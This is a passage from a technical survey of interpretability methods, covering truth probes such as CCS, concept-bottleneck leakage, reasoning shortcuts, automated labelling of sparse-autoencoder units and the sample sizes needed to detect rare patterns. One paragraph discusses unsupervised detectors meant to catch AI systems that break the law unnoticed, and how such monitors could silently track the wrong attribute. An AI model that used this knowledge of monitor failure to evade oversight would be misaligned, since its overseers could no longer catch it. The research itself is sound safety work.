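Truth is one concept for which people would particularly like a detector, but nobody has reliable labels for questions that people can't answer. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to find a truth direction without labels. It turns each question q into two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". It subtracts the average activation of each group, to remove the trace of the final word, and then trains a probe p to minimise

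[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term discourages the probe from giving both texts a probability of one half.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this loss does not single out truth. Let h(q) be any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it contains a 7, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If a probe outputs p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q), the probabilities add up to one and one of them is zero. Both terms of the loss are then zero, so a probe that detects sevens can achieve a perfect loss.

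The proof shows that such a probe is possible in principle, but not that training will find it. The researchers tested this by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. Without the extra words, CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. With them, accuracy fell to chance. The simpler methods separated the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting weights. In a less artificial test, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion of the review from someone called Alice. The methods then mostly detected Alice's opinion.

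More recently, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in other methods, including some that train on easy questions with known answers with the aim of generalising to hard ones. On maths problems, adding a character who agreed at random with one of two proposed solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. On political statements, most methods tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Combining many probes avoided this error but did not work reliably elsewhere.

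Training on true labels doesn't remove the problem either. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of this kind. But between layers 4 and 10, they got negated sentences almost entirely backwards, scoring the false ones above the true ones. A detector of whether a city and a country belong together would make this mistake, because a sentence such as "Paris is not in Australia" is true when they don't. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same sentences also worked on negated ones, although statements that required counting or arithmetic remained difficult.

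Language models may well have a truth direction, even though a detector named "truth" can follow something else. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes one that forms in a one-layer toy model, even when all the training sequences are true. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that truth is linearly readable in small language models, but that when a model knows fewer of the facts, a single direction captures less of what a full linear probe can find.

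### Extra information in a concept's value

A probe is added to a finished model, which can produce its answer without the probe. A concept bottleneck model has to use its named concepts, because an encoder predicts them and a head computes the answer from those predictions. This should make the model easy to check, since a person can read the concepts and correct any that look wrong.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe the main ways to train one. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concepts, while the head separately learns to get from the true concepts to the answer. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

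λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the answer)

where λ sets the relative importance of getting the concepts right.

Training the encoder and head jointly encourages leakage. Suppose the encoder gives "apology" a probability of 0.95 in apology letters that include an order number and 0.85 in those that don't. A reader would take both to mean that an apology is present, but the head can use the difference to infer whether there is an order number. If that information helps the head predict the answer, training will tend to preserve the difference.

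Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts describing a local biopsy, such as tumour grade, which reflects how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. Training may lead the model to encode that fact in its value for tumour grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade will also overwrite the hidden information, and the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

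Leakage also occurred in a test on artificial data with two yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is yes if either concept is present. With λ = 1, the value for the first concept varied with the second concept and with the answer. With λ = 0.01, its values were distributed more like the answer than like the concept. Other causes of leakage include an incomplete list of concepts, a head that can't express the true relation between concepts and answer, and using a vector for each concept instead of one number.

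Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 should leave less room for extra information, but reports of its effect on leakage differ. Parisini and colleagues say that models with rounded concepts and independent training have no leakage by definition. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, report an earlier finding that rounded concepts leak more than probabilities do. The difference may come from training, since the earlier study looked at models that learned concepts and answers jointly. Even with independent training, the encoder's mistakes can correlate with the answer, which the measure proposed by Makonnen and colleagues would count as leakage.

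Sinha and Zhang also review evidence that these encoders rely on the wrong parts of an image. Maps of the regions that influence each concept often include irrelevant background. In another study, researchers covered the part of an image that showed a concept, and the models still produced values for it.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Leakage adds information to a concept's value, but a concept can also lose most of its meaning. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models trained on correct final answers but without concept labels. A reasoning shortcut occurs when such a model gets the answers right using concepts that don't mean what they should.

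In the main example, the model takes images of two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. An encoder fills one slot for each digit, and a fixed rule adds the slots and checks whether the total is odd. For images of a 3 and an 8, the slots should contain 3 and 8, which add up to 11, so the answer is "odd". But if the encoder puts a 1 in the slot for every odd digit and a 0 for every even one, the slots contain 1 and 0, which add up to 1, and the answer is still "odd".

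This works for every pair of digits, because a sum is odd exactly when one number is odd and the other is even. The answers are always correct, so training has no error left to reduce and doesn't push the slots towards the true digits. Someone who takes the slot's name literally will read a 1 whenever the image shows a 3, 5, 7 or 9.

A model that also has to learn the rule has many more ways to go wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts for the task restricted to the digits 0 to 4 when the rule is fixed, and about 100,000 when the model learns it. Their experiments suggest such shortcuts are common. One model had an F1 score of 0.99 on the answers but 0.07 on the digits, where 1 means every prediction is correct. When the task was to report the sum, which provably allows no shortcuts, most models recovered the digits well.

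The shortcut does not harm the answers as long as every kind of pair appears in training. The researchers then left out all pairs with an even digit before an odd one. A model can now put 1 for odd and 0 for even in its slots, subtract the second slot from the first, and answer "odd" if the result is 1. This method is correct for the three kinds of pair in training but wrong for the missing kind, where the result is −1. A concept bottleneck model trained on this data scored 0.99 on the familiar kinds and 0.01 on the missing kind.

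Providing the true digits as concept labels raised the score on the missing pairs to 0.40. Training the rule on true digits, without concept labels, left the score at 0.01, but doing both raised it to 0.97. Less demanding remedies, such as requiring the concepts to contain enough information to redraw the image, did not improve the concepts on the original task.

### When a correlate is good enough

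Someone who only wants correct predictions may not care what a detector responds to. If new data have the same mix of concept and correlate as the test data, test accuracy is a fair estimate of future accuracy. The researcher's letter detector would still be right 90% of the time, and rebuilding it might not be worth the effort.

But that average hides the fact that the detector misses all 100 apologies outside letters, so it would be useless to someone looking for personal apologies. The 90% also depends on the mix of documents. If the company ran the same detector only on customer-service letters, half of which contain an apology, it would flag every letter and its accuracy would fall to 50%. The handwritten-digit model failed in a similar way on pairs that were missing from its training.

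Even if the data stay the same, it matters that a detector has learned a correlate instead of the named concept once people act on the name. A doctor who corrects a model's tumour grade needs that number to represent the grade, however accurate the model's treatment recommendations have been. An engineer who pushes a model's activations along the "apology" direction to make it apologise more may get more business letters instead.

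It can also be impossible to tell whether new data resemble the old. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using an unsupervised method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. There would be no labelled cases to test the detector on, so if it followed some other attribute, people might not notice until it failed badly.

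## How labels are written, and which patterns they leave out

Unlike a probe, an SAE unit has only an index number until someone works out what activates it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, put typical SAEs at between 16,384 and 262,144 units, and note that researchers who inspect units by hand usually manage about a hundred. Language models therefore write most labels. Bills and colleagues introduced this method for neurons in 2023, and later researchers adapted it to SAEs. It usually goes as follows:

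1. Run the network on a large collection of text and record each unit's activation on each passage.
2. Choose a few passages that activate the unit.
3. Give them to a second language model, the explainer, and ask what they have in common.
4. Keep its answer, usually a phrase or a sentence, as the label.

Each step discards information, so a pattern can disappear before the explainer has even seen an example.

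### One neuron on three corpora

The label a neuron gets can depend on the text used to find it. Two years before automated labelling, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT and read the ones that most strongly activated particular neurons in its last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who had used only one of these corpora would have found a clear label and had no reason to doubt it.

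Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Two annotators read the top ten sentences for each of 25 neurons, mixed in with groups of ten random sentences, without knowing which were which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' groups, compared with 14% of the random ones. But the patterns changed with the corpus, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four.

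The annotators also read the top sentences for random directions in activation space, and found patterns in 82% of those groups. A clear pattern among the top ten is therefore weak evidence that a unit represents anything in particular. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute these patterns partly to the fact that similar sentences lie close together in BERT's activation space, so the ten furthest along any direction often resemble one another. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest ten come from a different neighbourhood for each corpus. Some of the patterns may have been annotators' mistakes.

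The effect may be weaker for SAE units, since they are trained to be inactive on most text. But the corpus still limits what a label can capture. If every apology in the corpus comes from a customer-service letter, the examples will often contain order numbers, and the explainer will have no evidence of whether the unit is also active on apologies between friends.

### Strong and weak examples

The simplest way to choose examples is to take the few passages that activate the unit most strongly, but passages that activate it less strongly may have little in common with them. In an informal experiment from 2026, described in a forum post, the author took 40 random units from an SAE for Gemma 3 27B, a Google language model, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, label each one from its top five examples. One label was about instructional text on Redbubble, a website that prints designs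 to order. The top three examples are guides to making money there, but the fourth looks like a list of common questions from a shop selling honey, the seventh is a release note about a bug fix, and the eighth is an encyclopaedia-style article about an Indian bandit.

Across the 40 units, labels written from the top five examples predicted activity on the next ten hardly better than chance. The sample is small, and the author singled out the Redbubble unit because two labelling methods disagreed sharply about it. That unit may also have no coherent pattern. Still, the mismatch begins within the eight strongest activations, and an explainer shown only the top three would not have seen it.

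Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested the choice of examples more systematically in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*. They trained SAEs on the activations of image models, using computer-generated faces, microscope slides of head and neck cancer, and satellite photographs. GPT-4.1 wrote a label for each unit after seeing images that activated it and images that didn't. Each label's F1 score measured how well GPT-4.1, given only the label, could pick out new images that activate the unit, and guessing would score about 50%.

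| Examples drawn from | Faces | Tissue slides | Satellite photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 90% of activations | 59.3% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Strongest 50% | 62.0% | 69.5% | 71.2% |
| Strongest 10% | 64.9% | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| The very strongest images only | 64.1% | 63.6% | 65.0% |

Images that activated a unit strongly gave better labels for the faces, but images from a wider range of activations worked better for the slides and photographs. Meissen and colleagues suggest that the strongest activations in real data often come from unusual images. For instance, a unit for tissue that has taken up little stain may activate most strongly on empty slides, which also contain little stain. An explainer given only those slides might label the unit "blank image" without mentioning tissue. The generated faces probably include fewer such unusual images. The strongest images also tend to resemble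 one another, which makes it harder to tell what else the unit responds to.

Showing the explainer more images helped on all three collections. For the faces, labels scored 48.2% with one example, 59.3% with eight and 60.9% with 24, so most of the gain came by the eighth example. Extra examples may matter more for a pattern that only some of them share. Among 24 of the tagged apologies in the invented example, about four would contain a 7, and the explainer would have to detect the 7 in those four and include it in the label.

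### What the explainer compares them with

If an explainer is given only examples that activate a unit, it has no evidence about which of their shared properties matter. If the examples are letters of apology, for instance, they are usually polite, but so are most other letters. Examples that don't activate the unit, called negatives, can help to rule out politeness. Meissen and colleagues compared several ways of choosing negatives, and repeated the test on faces with Qwen3-VL, a smaller model from Alibaba, as the explainer.

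| Negatives | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL | Tissue slides | Satellite photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 52.9% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random images | 65.9% | 66.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Similar real images | 59.7% | 59.0% | 63.4% | 61.8% |
| Generated images | 67.2% | 64.7% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

Random negatives helped, although the gain on the slides was too small to distinguish from noise. But they mainly rule out properties that are common everywhere. Random passages are seldom apologies, so comparing them with the tagged apologies would draw attention to the apologies and not to the sevens. To reveal the digit, the negatives would have to be apologies that don't activate the unit. Inputs that fit the label or closely resemble the tagged examples but don't activate the unit are called hard negatives.

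Meissen and colleagues looked for close matches among real images. They took the activations of an image that activated the unit, lowered them along the unit's direction, and used the real image with the nearest activations as a negative example. In every test, these negatives gave worse labels than random images did. The researchers think that real images that differ in just one concept are rare, so the nearest match usually differs in other ways too, and the explainer may describe one of those differences instead.

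They also generated pairs of images to order. Let z be an image's activations, v the unit's direction and a the unit's current value. To give the unit a new value a*, they computed

z* = z + (a* − a) v / ‖v‖²

which changes the activations along v and nowhere else. A generator then drew one image from activations with a high value and another from activations with a low value. If this works perfectly, the two images show the same face with and without, say, glasses.

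The generated pairs beat random negatives on the faces when GPT-4.1 was the explainer, but not when Qwen3-VL was, and they did worse on the slides and photographs. Meissen and colleagues explain that someone can remove glasses from a face, whereas it is unclear what a photograph of open water should show without the water. Imperfect generators may be another reason. When the researchers generated faces from unaltered activations and passed them back through the image model, the new activations had an average cosine similarity of only 0.75 with the originals, so the images in a pair may differ in ways unrelated to the unit.

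Even with perfect pairs, the explainer could still choose which part of a pattern to label. If a unit's direction combines apologies with sevens, one half of each pair would contain both and the other half neither, so a label that mentioned only the apologies would still seem right. On the faces, 281 of the SAE's 512 units had no label that scored above 75%, with either random or generated negatives.

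### Asking for a single concept

The instructions to the explainer also discourage it from mentioning minor patterns. Meissen and colleagues asked for the single visual concept that separates the two groups of images, and added "Focus on the main concept, not small details." This is reasonable because people want short labels, but an explainer that detected a digit in four of 24 passages would follow such instructions by leaving the digit out.

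An explainer can also name the wrong thing. The researchers trained probes for 14 known attributes of the faces and had GPT-4.1 label them as if nobody knew what they were. The resulting labels scored 85.2% on average, close to the 88.2% for the attributes' real names. Most were right or nearly right, but some had drifted:

| Attribute used to train the probe | Label from GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| Red lipstick | Dark/Black Lipstick |
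| Dark hair | Visible natural hair (no head coverings) |
| Mouth open | Wide open mouth (shouting/screaming expression) |
| Blonde hair | Light blonde hair and pale pigmentation |

The probes might be partly responsible. A hat hides most of a person's hair, so a probe trained to detect dark hair could easily learn to respond to bare heads. The label would then describe the probe more accurately than "dark hair" does. Alternatively, the positive examples shown to the explainer may have happened to include few hats, which would produce the same label.

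### When several explainers agree

One possible safeguard is to ask several explainers and see whether they agree. Kim and colleagues built a system to do this, borrowing from social research, where several people often categorise the same interviews independently. They applied it to an SAE with 16,384 units, trained on Gemma 2 9B. Each unit came with 20 examples, five from each quarter of its range of activation strengths, so that weaker activations were represented too. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each wrote a label for the unit, and three scores measured how well each label distinguished text that activates the unit from text that doesn't.

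Three interpretability researchers then used the system to sort the units into five categories, including "Missed Syntax", for units whose labels omit a surface pattern that the examples share, such as a prefix. "Missed Context" is for units whose labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone. "Noisy Activation" is for units whose examples have no coherent pattern, and "Incoherent Splitting" is for cases where two units divide one concept arbitrarily. Each researcher assigned a final category to about a hundred units, and a classifier used those judgements to categorize the rest.

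| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| Missed Syntax | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Missed Context | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Noisy Activation | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Incoherent Splitting | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Between 5% and 9% of units ended up in the two categories for missed patterns, Missed Syntax and Missed Context. These figures are rough because the classifier had very few examples to learn from. No expert personally assigned more than six units to Missed Syntax or more than three to Missed Context. One of the researchers behind the system later went through 233 of the units more slowly, with help from a language model. The experts' judgements matched the researcher's fairly well, with an F1 score, averaged over the categories, of 0.60 to 0.65. The classifier scored only 0.23 to 0.29, although the 233 units included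 many hard cases.

The true share of incomplete labels could well be higher. One expert found surface patterns easier to overlook than patterns of meaning, so experts may have rated some units as well explained when the label missed a syntactic pattern. The two categories also cover only patterns that the examples share. If a unit's 20 examples were all apologies and four of them contained a 7, an expert would probably call the label "apologies" a good explanation.

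How Kim and colleagues calculate agreement shows what it can miss. They split each label into phrases and group phrases with similar meanings. Each explainer has a total weight of one, divided equally among its phrases. A phrase's weight counts in full if all three explainers have a phrase like it, half if two do, and not at all if only one does. The consensus score is the sum of the counted weights divided by three.

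If all three explainers write only "apologies", the score is 1, the maximum. If one of them also notices the digit and writes "apologies" and "text containing a 7", the score falls to (1 + 1 + ½)/3, or about 0.83, because half of that explainer's weight is now on a phrase that nobody else used.

Explainers can easily miss the same patterns, since they receive similar examples and similar requests for a common theme. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may reflect shared biases, which is why they also use scores. But Llama, which wrote one of the labels, also produced two of the three scores. Scores can also be too high. When the researchers categorised units using score thresholds instead of experts, 58% of the units that belonged in Noisy Activation were classed as Well-Explained.

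Agreement among explainers can still be informative. For one unit, the explainers converged on "missing". After reading this label, an expert looked for the word in the examples, found few matches, and judged the label inadequate. The expert then looked more closely, saw that the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the judgement. Agreement therefore gives some support to the concept that a label names, but much less to the claim that the label is complete.

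An explainer that examines one unit at a time cannot detect some omissions, because the omitted words never appear among that unit's examples. One of the experts compared two units and found that the first was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activated the second. This looks like the absorption of "short" in the earlier experiments on first letters.

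### Labels made from activations

A unit also has a direction in activation space, which doesn't depend on anyone's choice of examples. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to write a label from that direction alone. While the model processes a fixed prompt, they add the unit's decoder direction v to its activations h at one layer:

h′ = h + α n v / ‖v‖

Here n is the average length of the activations at that point, and α sets the strength of the addition. They then train the later layers to produce an existing label for the unit.

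After training on 48,000 units, the best version produced labels for new units that matched the existing ones in 52.3%, 80.5% and 56.1% of cases on three test sets, as judged by a language model. The untrained model's labels matched in less than 3% of cases. The decoder direction evidently carries much of the information in the labels. But Meng and colleagues point out that a match doesn't show a label is correct, because explainers wrote the existing labels using top examples. The new model may therefore have learned to omit whatever those labels omit.

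In a few cases the model did better. One unit consistently activated most strongly on the word "forever". Its existing label described lasting, enduring and eternal states, while the new label was "forever". The researchers chose such cases to illustrate differences, so the examples don't show how often the model picks up a surface pattern that an explainer missed.

Another experiment suggests how a mixed unit might be labelled. Meng and colleagues added the directions of two units in equal parts, one for love and enthusiasm and one for coffee, and the model wrote "love of coffee". That label names both concepts but reads as one idea. A real unit with this direction might also be active on love letters or coffee prices, and readers couldn't tell that from the label. If the direction pointed only slightly towards the second concept, the label might not mention it at all.

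A label made from the decoder direction also can't reveal absorption. In the simple model of absorption described earlier, the "starts with S" unit has the same decoder direction whether or not it is active on "short", because the exception is in its encoder.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation, from one position in one text, instead of a unit. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together, both based on the language model under study. One turns an activation h into a description d of several paragraphs. The other tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and its attempt is R(d). Training minimises the average of

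‖h − R(d)‖²

so the descriptions have to contain information about the activation. The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals.

The descriptions have proved useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. In one such case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated responses. The researchers could also change what the model does by editing a description. They took a description of the model's activation midway through a rhyme, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits. They then rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme as intended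 about half the time. All of this evidence comes from the method's developers, who also report that the descriptions contain many false claims.

An NLA doesn't have to find what several passages share, so it could mention a digit that appears in only one of them. But if the digit barely changes the activation, leaving it out hardly affects the reconstruction. The descriptions are also least reliable about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA got the general subject right but named a source that the passage never mentioned. The model that writes the descriptions can guess likely details from the rest of an activation, so a mention of an order number wouldn't prove that the activation encodes one.

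The warm-up before the main training may reinforce the preference for broad themes. During the warm-up, the describing model learns from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers asked Claude for the four or five features most important for predicting the next words, and they acknowledge that training on these summaries introduces unknown biases.

To label a unit this way, someone still has to choose activations and combine their descriptions. In the forum post's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote labels from an NLA's descriptions of the activations in each unit's top five examples. Across the 40 units, these labels scored about the same as the ordinary ones, close to chance. The Redbubble unit got a broader label about online product listings and selling guides, which fits the honey shop but not the bug fix or the bandit.

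## Counting how many examples reveal a pattern present in a minority

Explainers usually read between 5 and 24 examples of a unit before labeling it. Whether that is enough to reveal a pattern depends on how common the pattern is. In the invented example, 18% of the tagged apologies contain a 7, compared with 4% of the apologies that leave the unit inactive.

### What a handful of examples can show

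If someone draws n tagged passages at random, the chance that none of them contains a 7 is (1 − 0.18)ⁿ.

| Passages drawn | Chance of no 7 | Average number with a 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 14% | 1.8 |
| 20 | 2% | 3.6 |
| 50 | 0.005% | 9.0 |

Twenty passages will almost certainly include at least one with a 7, but about 16 of them will be counterexamples to "contains a 7" when an explainer is asked what they have in common. The explainer also can't determine whether three or four sevens are unusual. Twenty apologies drawn at the lower rate of 4% would include three or more sevens about 4% of the time, and a reader who would notice any of a hundred equally rare oddities should expect to find about four of them by chance.

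Choosing the strongest examples can make the pattern much harder to find. Suppose the digit 7 pushes weak apologies over the threshold, and all 180 passages with a 7 fall in the weakest quarter of the 1,000 tagged passages. The strongest 750 then contain no 7s, so reading the top 50 examples is no better for finding the pattern than reading the top five.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical procedure that avoids this by giving the explainer a small sample from across the unit's range of activation. With five passages from each quarter, the weakest five would contain 3.6 sevens on average and the other fifteen none. A random draw of twenty would contain the same number on average, but spread through the sample. The explainer would have a fair chance of detecting the pattern if the passages were labelled by quarter, but not if they were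 given as a shuffled list.

### How many passages a comparison needs

A program can count sevens in every passage, so nobody has to notice them. The researcher then needs enough passages to tell a real difference from chance. Let p₁ be the true share of tagged passages with a 7 and p₂ the share among the others, and suppose she draws n passages from each group. The difference she observes varies from sample to sample, with a standard error of

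√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

She accepts a difference as real if it exceeds z_α standard errors, where chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, in a fraction α of samples. For α = 5%, z_α is 1.96. But if the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed one would fall short half the time. To detect it 80% of the time (80% power), the true difference has to be larger by a further z_β = 0.84 standard errors. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to z_α + z_β standard errors and solving for n gives

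n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For the digit, the bracket is 0.1476 + 0.0384 = 0.186 and the squared difference is 0.0196, so n is about 75 passages per group. She would expect 13 or 14 sevens in one group and three in the other. With counts that small, the formula is only approximate, and an exact test would need somewhat more passages. Near-copies also raise the number needed, because 75 letters written from one template provide less evidence than 75 independent letters.

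This assumes that she had the 7 in mind beforehand. If she tests 10,000 attributes at the 5% level and none of them makes a difference, she should still expect about 500 to look significant. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, so she would test each attribute at 0.0005%. This keeps the chance of at least one false alarm at or below 5%, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. The stricter level also raises z_α to about 4.56 and n to about 280.

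Testing 10,000 times as many candidate attributes therefore requires less than four times as many passages. The size of the gap between the groups matters far more. To tell 6% from 4%, she would need about 1,860 passages per group for one attribute named beforehand and about 6,930 for 10,000 attributes.

Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, applies this kind of test to roughly 10,000 SAE units at once to learn, for example, what people write about more often after reading a piece of information in an experiment. Each unit becomes a yes-or-no indicator for each text, and the test compares how often it is "yes" in the two groups. Carlson's procedure uses resampling to estimate the dependence between tests, which makes it more sensitive than Bonferroni, which allows for the worst possible dependence. It can also control the chance of k or more false discoveries,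 with k above 1, a sensible trade-off when each candidate will be tested again anyway. Carlson proves that the guarantee holds in large samples even when concepts far outnumber texts, and recommends the method for datasets of only several hundred texts.

### What to compare the tagged passages with

If the researcher compares tagged apologies with random text, sevens may be more common in the apologies only because apologies tend to come from business letters, which are full of numbers. Comparing them with apologies that don't activate the unit avoids this, because both groups then contain apologies. The researcher still needs a way to identify apologies among the inactive passages. A language model that recognised only the word "sorry" would make that group too narrow.

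Two groups of apologies can also differ in genre. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, cite an earlier finding that talk of national parks predicts the party of a member of Congress. National parks aren't a partisan subject, but public land is unevenly spread across the states. Genre could explain the sevens in the same way:

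| Passages with an apology | Tagged, with a 7 | Untagged, with a 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service letters | 178 of 900 (19.8%) | 20 of 100 (20.0%) |
| Everything else | 2 of 100 (2.0%) | 20 of 900 (2.2%) |
| All | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |

The gap disappears within each row, so the researcher should stop worrying about the digit and look into the unit's preference for letters, which the label also omits.

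However, matching on the wrong variable can hide a real effect. Suppose the unit responds to numbers of any kind, and 450 of the tagged passages and 100 of the others contain a number. If 40% of the passages with a number contain a 7, the counts of passages with a 7 are again 180 and 40. A researcher who compares only passages that contain a number holds fixed what the unit responds to, so she will find sevens in 40% of both groups and may conclude that digits don't matter.

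Matching can also create an effect. Suppose the unit responds to long apologies and ignores digits. A fifth of all apologies, long or short, quote an order number, and half of the order numbers contain a 7, so 10% of both groups contain a 7. The company files a letter as "serious" if it either apologises at length or quotes an order number. To compare similar letters, the researcher uses only serious ones. This keeps all the long apologies, 10% of which contain a 7, but only the short apologies that quote an order number, 50% of which contain a 7. The digit seems five times as common when the unit is inactive, but only because of how the company files its letters.

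Xu and colleagues tested how much such adjustments help when someone chooses the right variable. They built pairs of text collections with known differences in topic from summaries of congressional bills, then searched for those differences with an SAE trained on text embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise whole texts). The baseline, lasso, is a regression that keeps only the few units that best predict which collection a text came from. The main alternative subtracts each subgroup's average, so that only differences within subgroups count, and then gives rare subgroups more weight. GPT-4.1 rated how closely each proposed difference matched the true one, from 0 to 1. When the relevant subgroups were rare in one collection, lasso scored 0.39 and the adjusted method scored 0.73, about the same as a language model shown examples of the true contrast.

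The adjusted method failed when a difference reversed direction between bills from before 2011 and later ones, scoring 0.45 against 0.48 for plain lasso. Another method, which lets a unit's effect vary between subgroups, scored 0.60 there but did no better than lasso on the rare subgroups. So it helps to know in advance which situation applies. On political speeches and classroom transcripts, experts rated the usefulness of differences found only by the adjusted method at 3.1 out of 5 on average, against 2.5 for those found only by lasso, but each average covers just five differences. Xu and colleagues say that their methods can't discover which variables to adjust for, and that the results aren't causal claims.

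### Where candidate attributes come from

Counting characters and words is the obvious first step. A program can count every digit, punctuation mark and common word exactly, so it would find the surplus of sevens at once. But such counts can be hard to interpret. For example, researchers found that the phrase "oil companies" is characteristic of Democratic speeches in Congress, but this doesn't show whether the speakers were praising or attacking the companies.

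Units from a second SAE can capture more of the meaning. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) train an SAE on embeddings of the texts to be compared and use lasso to pick the units that best predict some outcome. GPT-4o then labels each of these units from ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly. The corresponding label for Democratic speeches was that they criticise oil companies. The researcher's outcome would be whether an apology activates her unit.

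Surface patterns can also turn up this way. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses SAE units to compare the responses of several chat models. The differences it lists include requests for more context, but also backticks around technical terms, corrupted special characters and punctuation at the ends of lines. A single digit is less certain to show up, because an embedding that summarises a whole letter may retain little about one character in it.

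Movva and colleagues then checked their labels on held-out texts. GPT-4o-mini marked which texts fitted each label, and they used a regression to test whether the labels still predicted the outcome. Across news headlines, restaurant reviews and congressional speeches, 45 of 60 labels were significant after a Bonferroni correction, compared with 20 to 24 for three other methods. The other 15 weren't necessarily false alarms, because the regression included all 20 labels for a dataset, and a label that duplicated another could lose its significance.

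In tests with known answers, the method did less well at finding exactly the right attribute. Its labels matched the true categories with an average F1 score of 0.58 for five Wikipedia topics, 0.47 for fifteen, and 0.67 for five topics of congressional bills. Many of the misses were close, such as a label about highways in New York State where the true category was roads in the north-eastern United States.

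An imprecise label can also lose a difference that its unit detects. Take the gap in the average outcome between texts that activate a unit and texts that don't, where the outcome lies between 0 and 1. Movva and colleagues prove that replacing the unit with its label changes this gap by at most

(1 − m) / q

Here m is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the unit or the share of texts activating the unit that fit the label, whichever is smaller. Similarly, q is the share of all texts that don't activate the unit or the share that don't fit the label, whichever is smaller. It is usually close to 1. When m is one half, which is roughly what Huang and colleagues found for GPT-2 XL, the formula can't rule out that a gap of 50 percentage points disappears.

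A language model can also propose attributes after reading some texts from each group, but it has the same problem as an explainer that sees only a few examples. In Xu and colleagues' tests with rare subgroups, these proposals scored between 0.06 and 0.14. Labels that the model wrote for an arbitrary split of 20 texts scored 0.35 to 0.40. Telling the model which subgroup each text belonged to made no consistent difference.

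Peng and colleagues point out that a mistaken candidate does limited harm if someone checks it afterwards. For this check, the researcher should choose candidates using one set of passages and count again in a different set.

### Sorting the concepts that accompany a class of images

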